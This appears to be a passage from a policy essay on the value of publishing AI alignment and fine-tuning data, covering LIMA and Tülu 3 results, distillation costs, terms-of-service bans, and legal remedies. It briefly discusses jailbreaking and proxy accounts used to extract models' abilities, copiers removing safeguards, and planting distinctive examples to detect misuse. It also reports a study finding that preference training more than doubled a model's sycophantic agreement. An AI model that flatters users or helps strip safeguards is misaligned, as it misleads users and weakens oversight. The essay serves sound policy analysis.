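In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little fine-tuning data a good assistant needs. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter Llama on just 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the other 250 themselves. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The team concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge before fine-tuning, which mainly teaches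 it what style to use.

If that is right, a developer's example answers are easy to replace for general purposes, since a small team can write or select a thousand good ones. But the result also means a small part of a dataset can have a large effect. In the experiment on R1's political caution, 30 evasive answers were enough to make another model avoid questions about Taiwan. A rival might gain as much from a few hundred of a developer's best examples as from the whole collection.

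LIMA's judges rated the general quality of its responses, not how closely they resembled a particular assistant's. The model also learned much less about harmful requests, which only 13 of its thousand training examples covered. It answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 that were plainly malicious.

More data also helps with skills. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained on samples of different sizes from a set of 939,344 examples. Average scores kept rising up to the full set, with especially large gains in school arithmetic. The exception was a test of common misconceptions, where scores fell as the data grew.

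### Tülu 3 and Meta's unpublished data

Tülu 3 was Ai2's attempt to match commercial post-training in public. When Ai2 released it, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, had public post-training data. Ai2 published its examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning problems, along with its code and tests. It has since taken the same approach with its own OLMo models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the same main stages of post-training as Tülu 3.

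Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Meta had built its own assistants on the same models, using data it did not publish. The table compares the two assistants built on each base model.

| Test | Ai2, 8B | Meta, 8B | Ai2, 70B | Meta, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68.2 | 71.2 | 83.1 | 85.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 43.7 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 88.0 |
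| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 34.5 | 24.2 | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| Average of six safety tests | 85.5 | 75.2 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 65.1 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 74.1 |

Meta kept its data secret, but Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory, still produced assistants that did slightly better overall than Meta's. The comparison favors Ai2 somewhat, because Ai2 chose the tests and used them to guide its work.

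Ai2 did this largely with other companies' models. OpenAI's or Anthropic's models generated at least 385,000 of the answers in its fine-tuning set, about two fifths, and Ai2 made most of its preference pairs from answers that GPT-4o had scored. Tülu 3 is therefore also good evidence of what a developer can build with API access to other companies' models.

Lambert and colleagues also measured the effect of alignment data in the narrower sense, the roughly 111,000 fine-tuning examples that dealt with unsafe requests or others that a model should not simply carry out. When the team left out its safety datasets, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on the safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. A developer that lacked such examples could gain a lot by downloading them. But where the original answers came from weaker models, Ai2 had GPT-4o write new ones,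 so anyone with the same prompts could have bought similar answers.

Some of the gain also disappeared during Ai2's later training. The safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after preference training and to 85.5 after reinforcement learning. A rival that downloaded the safety examples would have to keep its later training from undoing their effect.

### The same examples on different base models

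Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same full set of examples and tested their mathematics.

| Base model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 76.2% |

On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen beat the slightly larger Llama by 18 points after the same training. The version of Qwen with extra mathematical text in its original training also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Alibaba's own assistant, built on the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen, scored 69.9%, 20 points more than the same base model after Ai2's fine-tuning. That comparison is uneven because Alibaba's assistant had completed post-training, while Ai2's version had only been through the first stage.

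Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, found an even larger difference in programming. Training on Tülu 3's examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on one programming test from 34.8% to 58.5%, but raised the score of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 0.6% to only 1.8%.

They also trained both models on SmolTalk, another group's dataset for small models. About 95% of Tülu 3's examples are single exchanges, many of them in mathematics and programming, while 70% of SmolTalk's are longer conversations. Yet the two datasets produced nearly the same results across 14 tests. Llama's average rose from 41.7 to 50.3 with Tülu 3's data and to 51.4 with SmolTalk, and SmolLM2's rose from 31.1 to 35.2 and 35.5, respectively. A developer denied either dataset could have used the other and reached almost the same average scores.

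These tests cover knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. None of them measures whether two models trained on the same data refuse the same requests or express uncertainty about the same things. The experiments therefore show that general-purpose examples are replaceable, but leave open whether the same is true of examples written to shape a particular assistant's judgment.

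### Preference pairs from someone else's model

Preference pairs depend more on which model they came from. Many developers now train directly on such pairs with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the same loss as a reward model, −log σ(r₁ − r₂), but calculates each score from the student's own probabilities:

r = β × log( q(y | x) / q₀(y | x) )

Here q is the student during training, q₀ is the same student before this stage began, and β is a constant. Training raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the student would almost never write the rejected answer, making it even less likely barely changes the student's behavior.

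Chen and colleagues measured this effect while distilling GPT-5-Chat into two student models with 3 billion parameters each. On a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o, the students scored 47.5 and 47.6 after plain imitation. Adding preference pairs that used the students' own earlier answers as the rejected ones raised the scores to 49.2 and 49.1. When the rejected answers came from a different model family, the scores rose only to 48.0 and 48.2, about a third of the improvement.

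Tülu 3 similarly reports that preference training worked better when some of the answers came from the model being trained than when all of them came from other models. Ai2 also took the prompts from three existing preference datasets, generated new answers and had an AI judge rate them. The new versions gave better results than the originals, so the prompts were still useful after the answers had become outdated.

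Stronger models seem to gain less from old answers. Ai2's own mixture beat UltraFeedback, a popular earlier dataset, by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points on the 70-billion-parameter one. The team suspected that this was because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the larger one. Ai2 also chose different preference mixtures for the two sizes, though both are Llama models.

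However, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that published preference data can transfer well. They trained six chat models from other developers on the preference pairs Ai2 had prepared for its smallest OLMo 2 model. The table gives each model's average gain on the four tests used for all seven models.

| Model trained on OLMo 2's preference pairs | Average gain (points) |
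|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, the intended model | 4.8 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 4.4 |
| Aya 23 8B | 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9 |

Four of the six gained nearly as much as the model the pairs were made for. The other two may have had less to learn because their developers had already turned them into assistants, while the OLMo model had been through only supervised fine-tuning. Curci and colleagues concluded that matching the data to the model was not important.

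The variety of the data probably explains why these pairs worked better than the borrowed ones in Chen's experiment. Many different models wrote the answers in Ai2's set, and an AI judge ranked them. Chen's borrowed rejections all came from a single model, and Curci and colleagues show why that causes trouble. Suppose the model that writes the preferred answers uses some stylistic feature in a share p₁ of them, and the model that writes the rejected ones uses it in a share p₂. A reader who looks only at that feature can then pick the preferred answer with

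accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p₁ − p₂|

If one model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer in 75% of pairs. The student can lower its loss by learning to use bullet points without getting better at answering. When Curci and colleagues replaced Ai2's answers with pairs from one larger and one smaller model, the average gains for four of the students fell from 0.5–3.8 points to 0.1–0.8 points.

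A commercial developer presumably collects most of its pairs from its own models. If it compares an old version with a new one, its data will contain this kind of shortcut. If both answers come from the same version, the shortcut largely disappears, but the rejected answers show only that model's mistakes. Either way, a rival would probably gain less from such pairs than the six chat models gained from Ai2's.

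Published data can evidently change a model's behavior, but a rival could also pick up faults by training on it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agrees with users just to please them. The rate more than doubled after training on Ai2's 260,000 preference pairs, and stayed high after reinforcement learning. It rose more with pairs that favored the larger model's answer by default than with pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

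### Getting scores for new answers

A published preference pair ranks only the two answers it contains, so it can't be used to look up whether a new answer from the student model is good. A rival can have new answers scored through an API, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, describe such repeated scoring by the teacher model as effective but expensive.

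The expense may be manageable. One of their training runs lasted 1,500 steps and produced about 1.5 million student answers. If grading each answer took 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, scoring them all would cost about $1,500 at the GPT-5.4 mini prices that Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech report ($0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens). A stronger grader, or one that reasoned before scoring, could cost many times more.

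A rival can avoid most of these queries by training its own critic, a second model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Generative adversarial distillation, a 2025 method, does this and uses the critic's scores as rewards. In Chen's comparison on everyday chat prompts, four students averaged 48.5 after plain imitation, 49.5 with this method, and 50.4 with Chen's own method, which uses the student's original answers and no critic.

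Chen's method was also much cheaper. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, compared with about 40 hours for the version with a critic. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, Chen's method would cost roughly $100 and the version with a critic roughly $1,000.

Cui and colleagues found that the critic learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, but can give nearly identical scores to all eight of the student's answers to a prompt. The kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used compares those eight scores with one another and divides by their standard deviation, so tiny, meaningless differences can become strong rewards. This happened for about 8.5% of prompts. Their correction reduced that to less than 2% and, they report, improved results for a range of teachers and students.

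Fresh answers from the student help only if they are judged accurately. When Chen and colleagues replaced the student's original answers with newer ones partway through training, one student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5, or to 47.8 if they did it later. Their method always treats the teacher's answer as better, which was a poor assumption once the student had improved. A rival in that position needs a grader that can tell which answer is better. Almost any strong model can judge general quality, but the developer's own grader might be hard to replace for difficult questions of conduct.

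### What a million answers would cost

Zhang and colleagues' experiment in reconstructing hidden reasoning gives a price for replacing example answers. They paid $173.28 for 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, or about 1.7 cents each. At the same rate, replacing every answer in the OLMo 2 fine-tuning set from the extraction study would cost

939,344 × $0.017328 ≈ $16,300

Answers from a stronger model cost more. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These prices were 6.7 and 5.6 times those of GPT-5.4 mini, so the same number of tokens would have cost between $90,000 and $109,000. The cost would be near the lower end, because output probably made up most of the bill. For any other model, every $10 in the price of a million output tokens adds at most $36,000 to the total.

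These sums assume long answers with a lot of reasoning, up to 3,850 output tokens each. Ordinary conversation is much cheaper. If answers averaged 500 tokens, output for the whole set would cost about $2,100 from GPT-5.4 mini or $11,700 at the Opus price.

For comparison, Ai2's supervised fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 used 64 graphics processors for 50 hours, which would cost about $9,600 at $3 per processor-hour. A company that can afford to train and sell a large model can afford to buy the answers. A release that gave it only those answers would save it between a few thousand dollars and a little over $100,000.

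### What the price leaves out

The calculation assumes that the rival already has 939,344 good prompts. Ai2 selected its prompts from a pool of about 23 million, though 22 million of those came from a single mathematics collection. It checked licenses, wrote some prompts by hand, and had GPT-4o generate varied prompts from descriptions of about 250,000 imaginary people. A rival can now download those prompts, but not the borderline requests that Anthropic and OpenAI have collected from their own users and testers.

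Expert judgment can cost far more than API queries. If a developer pays doctors or lawyers $60 an hour to decide how its model should answer 10,000 difficult questions, and each question takes 20 minutes, the bill is $200,000. A rival could get similar answers from the finished model for a few hundred dollars, if the rival knew which questions to ask and the model had learned the experts' answers well.

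Another omission is how to filter the data. Ai2 removed training prompts that overlapped with its tests, including 11.3% of one mathematics dataset. Djuhera and colleagues rated the examples in Tülu 3 and SmolTalk and kept only the highest-rated. Models trained on their first selection did worse at programming than models trained on a sample of Tülu 3's data, and the Llama model also did worse at following instructions. Their final selection matched or beat both original datasets on key tests with at least 14% fewer examples. A rival therefore needs to know which kinds of examples to keep, as well as which are well written.

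Graders of general quality are easy to replace. Lambert and colleagues had five models, including two from the open Llama family, score the same 10,000 prompts and answers. Models trained on the different sets of scores averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across the tests. But the graders all followed Ai2's instructions, which covered helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A rival would have no such ready substitute for a company's private instructions on scoring refusals.

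The cost of training environments is the hardest to estimate. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a required number of paragraphs. Developers now also train models on long tasks in simulated environments. A rival can have a model help build these environments, as Alibaba reportedly did with Claude, but a million question-and-answer pairs would not replace them.

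Finally, a developer knows which of its experiments failed. Ai2 reports testing more than a dozen combinations of preference datasets. Average scores ranged from 60.5 to 62.3, and adding data did not always help. Its special preference data for mathematics and programming improved neither skill. Most companies don't publish such results, and Djuhera and colleagues complain that even open projects often omit the experiments behind their final data proportions. Repeating such experiments is affordable at Ai2's scale, where preference training for the 8-billion-parameter model took 80 processor-hours, or about $240 at the same assumed price. For a model hundreds of times larger, each failed attempt could cost more than all the answers in the dataset.

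## Terms of service that ban training competitors

A rival could buy close to a million answers from a commercial model for between a few thousand dollars and a little over $100,000. But the companies that sell those answers forbid customers to train competing models on them, so a rival that obeys the ban can't use the answers in place of the developer's data. How much the ban matters therefore depends on whom it binds and what happens to those who break it.

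### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for individuals and another for businesses and developers. Individuals agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) or Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). API customers agree to OpenAI's Services Agreement or Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Google (2026) has general terms for all its services and adds the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) for developers.

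| Contract | Date of version | What the customer may not do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | January 1, 2026 | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| OpenAI, businesses | May 2025 | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions |
| Anthropic, individuals | October 8, 2025 | Use the service to develop competing products or services, "including to develop or train" AI models |
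| Anthropic, businesses | June 17, 2025 | Use the service "to build a competing product or service"; this covers training a rival AI model |
| Google, general | July 30, 2026 | Use AI-generated content "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology" |
| Google, Gemini API | March 23, 2026 | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" |

The date for Anthropic's business terms comes from *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' contracts. A newer version of OpenAI's business agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI's version for US government customers, approved in April 2026, has the same clause as the May 2025 version.

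Google's general terms are the broadest, because they cover any machine learning model, not only competing ones. Someone who trained a private spam filter on emails written by Gemini would break them. The Gemini API terms ban only competing models, and they take priority where they conflict with the general terms. The API terms also forbid attempts to extract the "underlying data", which would include recovering Gemini's alignment data with the method that worked on OLMo 2.

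OpenAI's business agreement lets customers use output to customize OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. It also lets them train models that mainly classify or organize data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models. Using a private reward model trained on OpenAI's output to train a competing assistant would presumably still count as using that output to develop a competitor, though a rival might argue that the reward model itself is allowed because it sorts answers into better and worse.

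OpenAI restricts what customers do with the output, while Anthropic restricts their purpose in using the service. Suppose a company collects a model's answers for its help desk and decides a year later to train a rival assistant on them. If the answers came from OpenAI, this would plainly break its clause. If they came from Claude, the company could argue that it never used Claude to build a competitor. Anthropic's business terms are wider in that they also forbid customers to support anyone else's attempt, so a customer that knowingly sold its logs to a rival developer would break them.

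Meta had a similar ban but dropped it with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. The *LLAMA 2 Community License* (2023) barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama 2 or its output, and Meta kept the restriction for Llama 3. Since Llama 3.1, anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output must put Llama's name at the start of the new model's name (*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, 2024, a comparison of the two texts). The *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same condition. Meta probably had less to lose than OpenAI, because it gave its models away. It would also have struggled to enforce the old ban, since people can run Llama on their own computers, where Meta can't see how they use the output.

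### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract normally binds only the people who accepted it. The blog post *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* therefore argues that once a user publishes OpenAI output under an open license, others can train on it without OpenAI's restrictions. It argues that the user can publish the output this way because OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the user.

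OpenAI's business agreement partly supports this reading. It defines output as what the service returns for the customer's own input, and excludes answers generated for other users. Even a company with its own OpenAI account could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover ChatGPT conversations that strangers have posted online, like those the Vicuna team trained on. The argument doesn't protect someone who posts answers in order to help a competitor, and a court might not accept such a literal reading.

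The same gap helps companies that buy access or transcripts from a reseller. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* summarizes an April 2026 report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which found vendors openly selling accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions, at a fraction of Anthropic's price. Many of those buyers may never have seen Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could act against the reseller, or accuse a buyer of knowingly encouraging the reseller to break its contract, but it would first have to find out where the buyer's data came from.

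### What breaking the contract costs

Closing the account is the easiest penalty to impose. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to suspend business customers who break the restrictions, and can do so without a court's permission.

A lawsuit for damages could recover little money. Anthropic's business contract excludes damages for lost profits and caps each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A rival that had paid $100,000 for Claude's answers in that period would owe at most $100,000, even if the resulting model cost Anthropic many times that in sales. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, and a court might refuse to apply it to a customer who opened accounts by fraud.

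OpenAI's business agreement protects it better, because it lets OpenAI claim lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions and removes the cap on damages for willful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate distillation. Anthropic's contract leaves the company free to seek a court order, and an order to stop selling the copied model could hurt a rival far more than capped damages.

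### Copyright, trade secrets and computer fraud

A developer that can't rely on its contract needs another legal right. Sokhansanj (2026) examines the possible ones in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, and finds most of them weak.

US copyright law protects only work with a human author, so it doesn't protect text that a model wrote without enough human contribution. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, notes that US courts confirmed this rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about work credited to an AI system. Karim adds that copyright doesn't cover ideas, systems or methods of operation. In *Lotus v. Borland*, for example, a court refused to protect a spreadsheet program's menu commands. A rival that copies how Claude handles a medical question without republishing Claude's answers is copying something closer to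 a method than a text.

Trade secret law does little to protect a model's ordinary answers, since developers sell them openly. The best precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a public website. Each quote was public, but the defendant had allegedly taken enough to reproduce a valuable part of a private database. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't extend to distillation, because it involved an existing database and alleged copying of software code.

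Full hidden reasoning has a better claim to protection, but in July Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers had obtained any. The extraction campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September may provide some.

Mark Lemley of Stanford and Peter Henderson of Princeton argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that models and their outputs are largely not copyrightable, so it is unclear whether a developer has anything to license. Developers can reply that the customer still made a promise, but federal copyright law can override a state contract claim that amounts to a copyright claim under another name. A lawsuit over reusing text that nobody owns might be such a claim. Courts disagree about how far this principle goes, so it is uncertain whether the bans are enforceable. Lemley and Henderson expect bans on competition to be harder to enforce than bans on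 harmful uses, and would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid.

Developers may have a better chance under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act, but getting around a barrier can be. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Sokhansanj argues that a distiller who returns under a false name after a ban might violate the Act in a similar way. An account ban can therefore help a developer in court even when it fails to keep the distiller out.

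Supporters of stronger protection cite the harm to developers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes Google's view that copying a model through its answers "effectively represents a form of intellectual property (IP) theft". In its April report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee recommended heavier civil and criminal penalties because, it said, companies treat the present ones as a tolerable cost of doing business. That is a good argument for punishing fraud more severely, but it doesn't show that developers should own their models' answers, which would also restrict customers who had committed no fraud.

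### Enforcement and Musk's admission

In 2024, Lemley and Henderson found that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or a court order. Since then, no AI developer appears to have filed a public lawsuit over distillation, although Anthropic and OpenAI have closed thousands of accounts. Sokhansanj mentions one recent suit that included a trade secret claim based on jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The parties settled before a court ruled on the claim.

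The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that developers expect to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic require arbitration for most disputes with business customers, so some claims may never have reached a public court. Suing would also require a company to reveal how it detects distillers, and many of the accused companies are in China.

Developers may also be reluctant because their own industry does the same thing. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk, while testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, acknowledged that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Musk's testimony doesn't establish how much data xAI took, how it obtained the data, or whether it broke OpenAI's terms. It also gives no figures for any other company, so it is poor evidence of how common the practice is. But it suggests that the ban doesn't always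 deter even an American company that OpenAI could easily sue.

### The White House memo and Congress

The US government has focused on foreign companies. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking to extract the abilities of American models. He also warned that copiers could deliberately remove a model's safeguards. According to ASIS, the administration planned to share information about these campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, and work with them on better defenses. It was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

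These plans resemble the recommendations that the US security agencies made in September. They would make querying American models harder but would not give developers ownership of the models' answers. Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, so the administration does not treat the technique itself as theft.

Also in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that Sokhansanj calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. Committee approval is an early step, and the bill will lapse if both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions might work better as a punishment than as a way to stop distillation, and instead recommends clearer antitrust rules, so that developers can warn one another about suspicious accounts, and a government study of how much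 distillation adds to dangerous abilities.

### Developers who trained on other people's work

Many critics find it hard to sympathize with the developers. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books, according to Computer Weekly. Music publishers have also sued it for $3 billion, and OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission, because the model analyzes statistical relationships between words and doesn't prevent the sale of the originals. It has also told a court that it could not license enough text for a model like Claude "at any price". A company that trains on Claude's answers could make similar arguments.

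The developers' best reply is that distillers broke an agreement. A company that opens an API account promises not to train a competitor, but most people whose writing is in a training set had no contract with the developer. A distilled model also competes directly with the model it imitates, while Claude rarely substitutes for a particular novel.

The first half of this reply is sound when the distiller accepted the terms, and stronger when it used a false name. But Anthropic's settlement was over pirated copies, so its critics can also object to how it obtained the material. The point about competition is less convincing for news publishers, who have accused OpenAI of competing with them for readers. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's work differed from what the Chinese companies had done, but had received no answer by publication.

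Developers' inconsistency undermines the case for new property rights in a model's answers, though it doesn't make distillation harmless or excuse fraud. Sokhansanj warns that a few companies would become even more dominant if developers could learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them.

### A license for published data

A developer that published its alignment data would lose most of these protections. Anyone could download the data without an account, so the developer could not ban users or track who had taken what. Downloaders would not bypass any access barrier, which rules out a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Publication would also end any trade secret protection for the data. While the dataset stays private, a developer has a much stronger legal claim against a hacker or former employee who takes it than against a customer who collects the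 model's answers.

The developer could attach a license that forbids training competing models, as Meta did with Llama 2. Copyright would support such a license better than it supports a ban on using outputs, because people write some of the alignment data, including principles, grading instructions and expert answers. The developer might also have some copyright in how it selected and arranged the rest. But a rival could argue, as AI developers do, that training on copyrighted text is fair use. US courts are less receptive to that defense when the copying harms the market for the original, but a developer that gives its dataset away would struggle to show lost sales.

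Asking people to register and accept the license before downloading would give the developer a contract with each of them and a list of their names. This would work only until someone posted a copy elsewhere, as happened with the first Llama models, because people who downloaded that copy would not have accepted the license.

The developer would also have to prove that a rival had used the data. That would be easiest if the rival released its model for download, as many Chinese laboratories do. The developer could prompt the model to generate training examples and compare them with those in its dataset, as Barbero's team did with OLMo 2. It could also plant a few distinctive examples in the dataset and test rivals' models for the resulting behavior. The experiment on R1's political caution suggests that 30 examples can be enough to produce a noticeable behavior. A careful rival might find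 and remove the planted examples, or reword the whole dataset before training on it.

Even with proof, a license would have limited force against a foreign company. A US court could award damages, but the developer might be unable to collect them if the company has few assets in the United States. An order against American businesses that sell or host the model might have more effect. Companies willing to open fraudulent accounts to get around one contract are also unlikely to respect a license on a file they can download anonymously.

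But the rivals most likely to ignore the license may also gain the least from the data. In the earlier hypothetical example, releasing the data added only 4 percentage points for a rival that could also train on the API's answers. Suppose another rival obeys the ban on training on those answers and matches the teacher on 60% of test prompts through its own work. If the published data alone would raise that to 75%, as in the earlier example, an unrestricted release would add 15 points.

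A license against competing use would therefore work best against companies that obey the law, which are also the rivals that unrestricted release would help most. It would do little to stop companies that break the law, which would still gain whatever the API can't supply, such as graders and reasoning about rules. The main drawback is that it would also bar small developers from using the data to make their own models safer, although the developer releasing the data could exempt them by applying the ban only to large competitors. Academics, journalists and auditors could still read the data to see what the developer had taught its model, because that doesn't require training a competitor.
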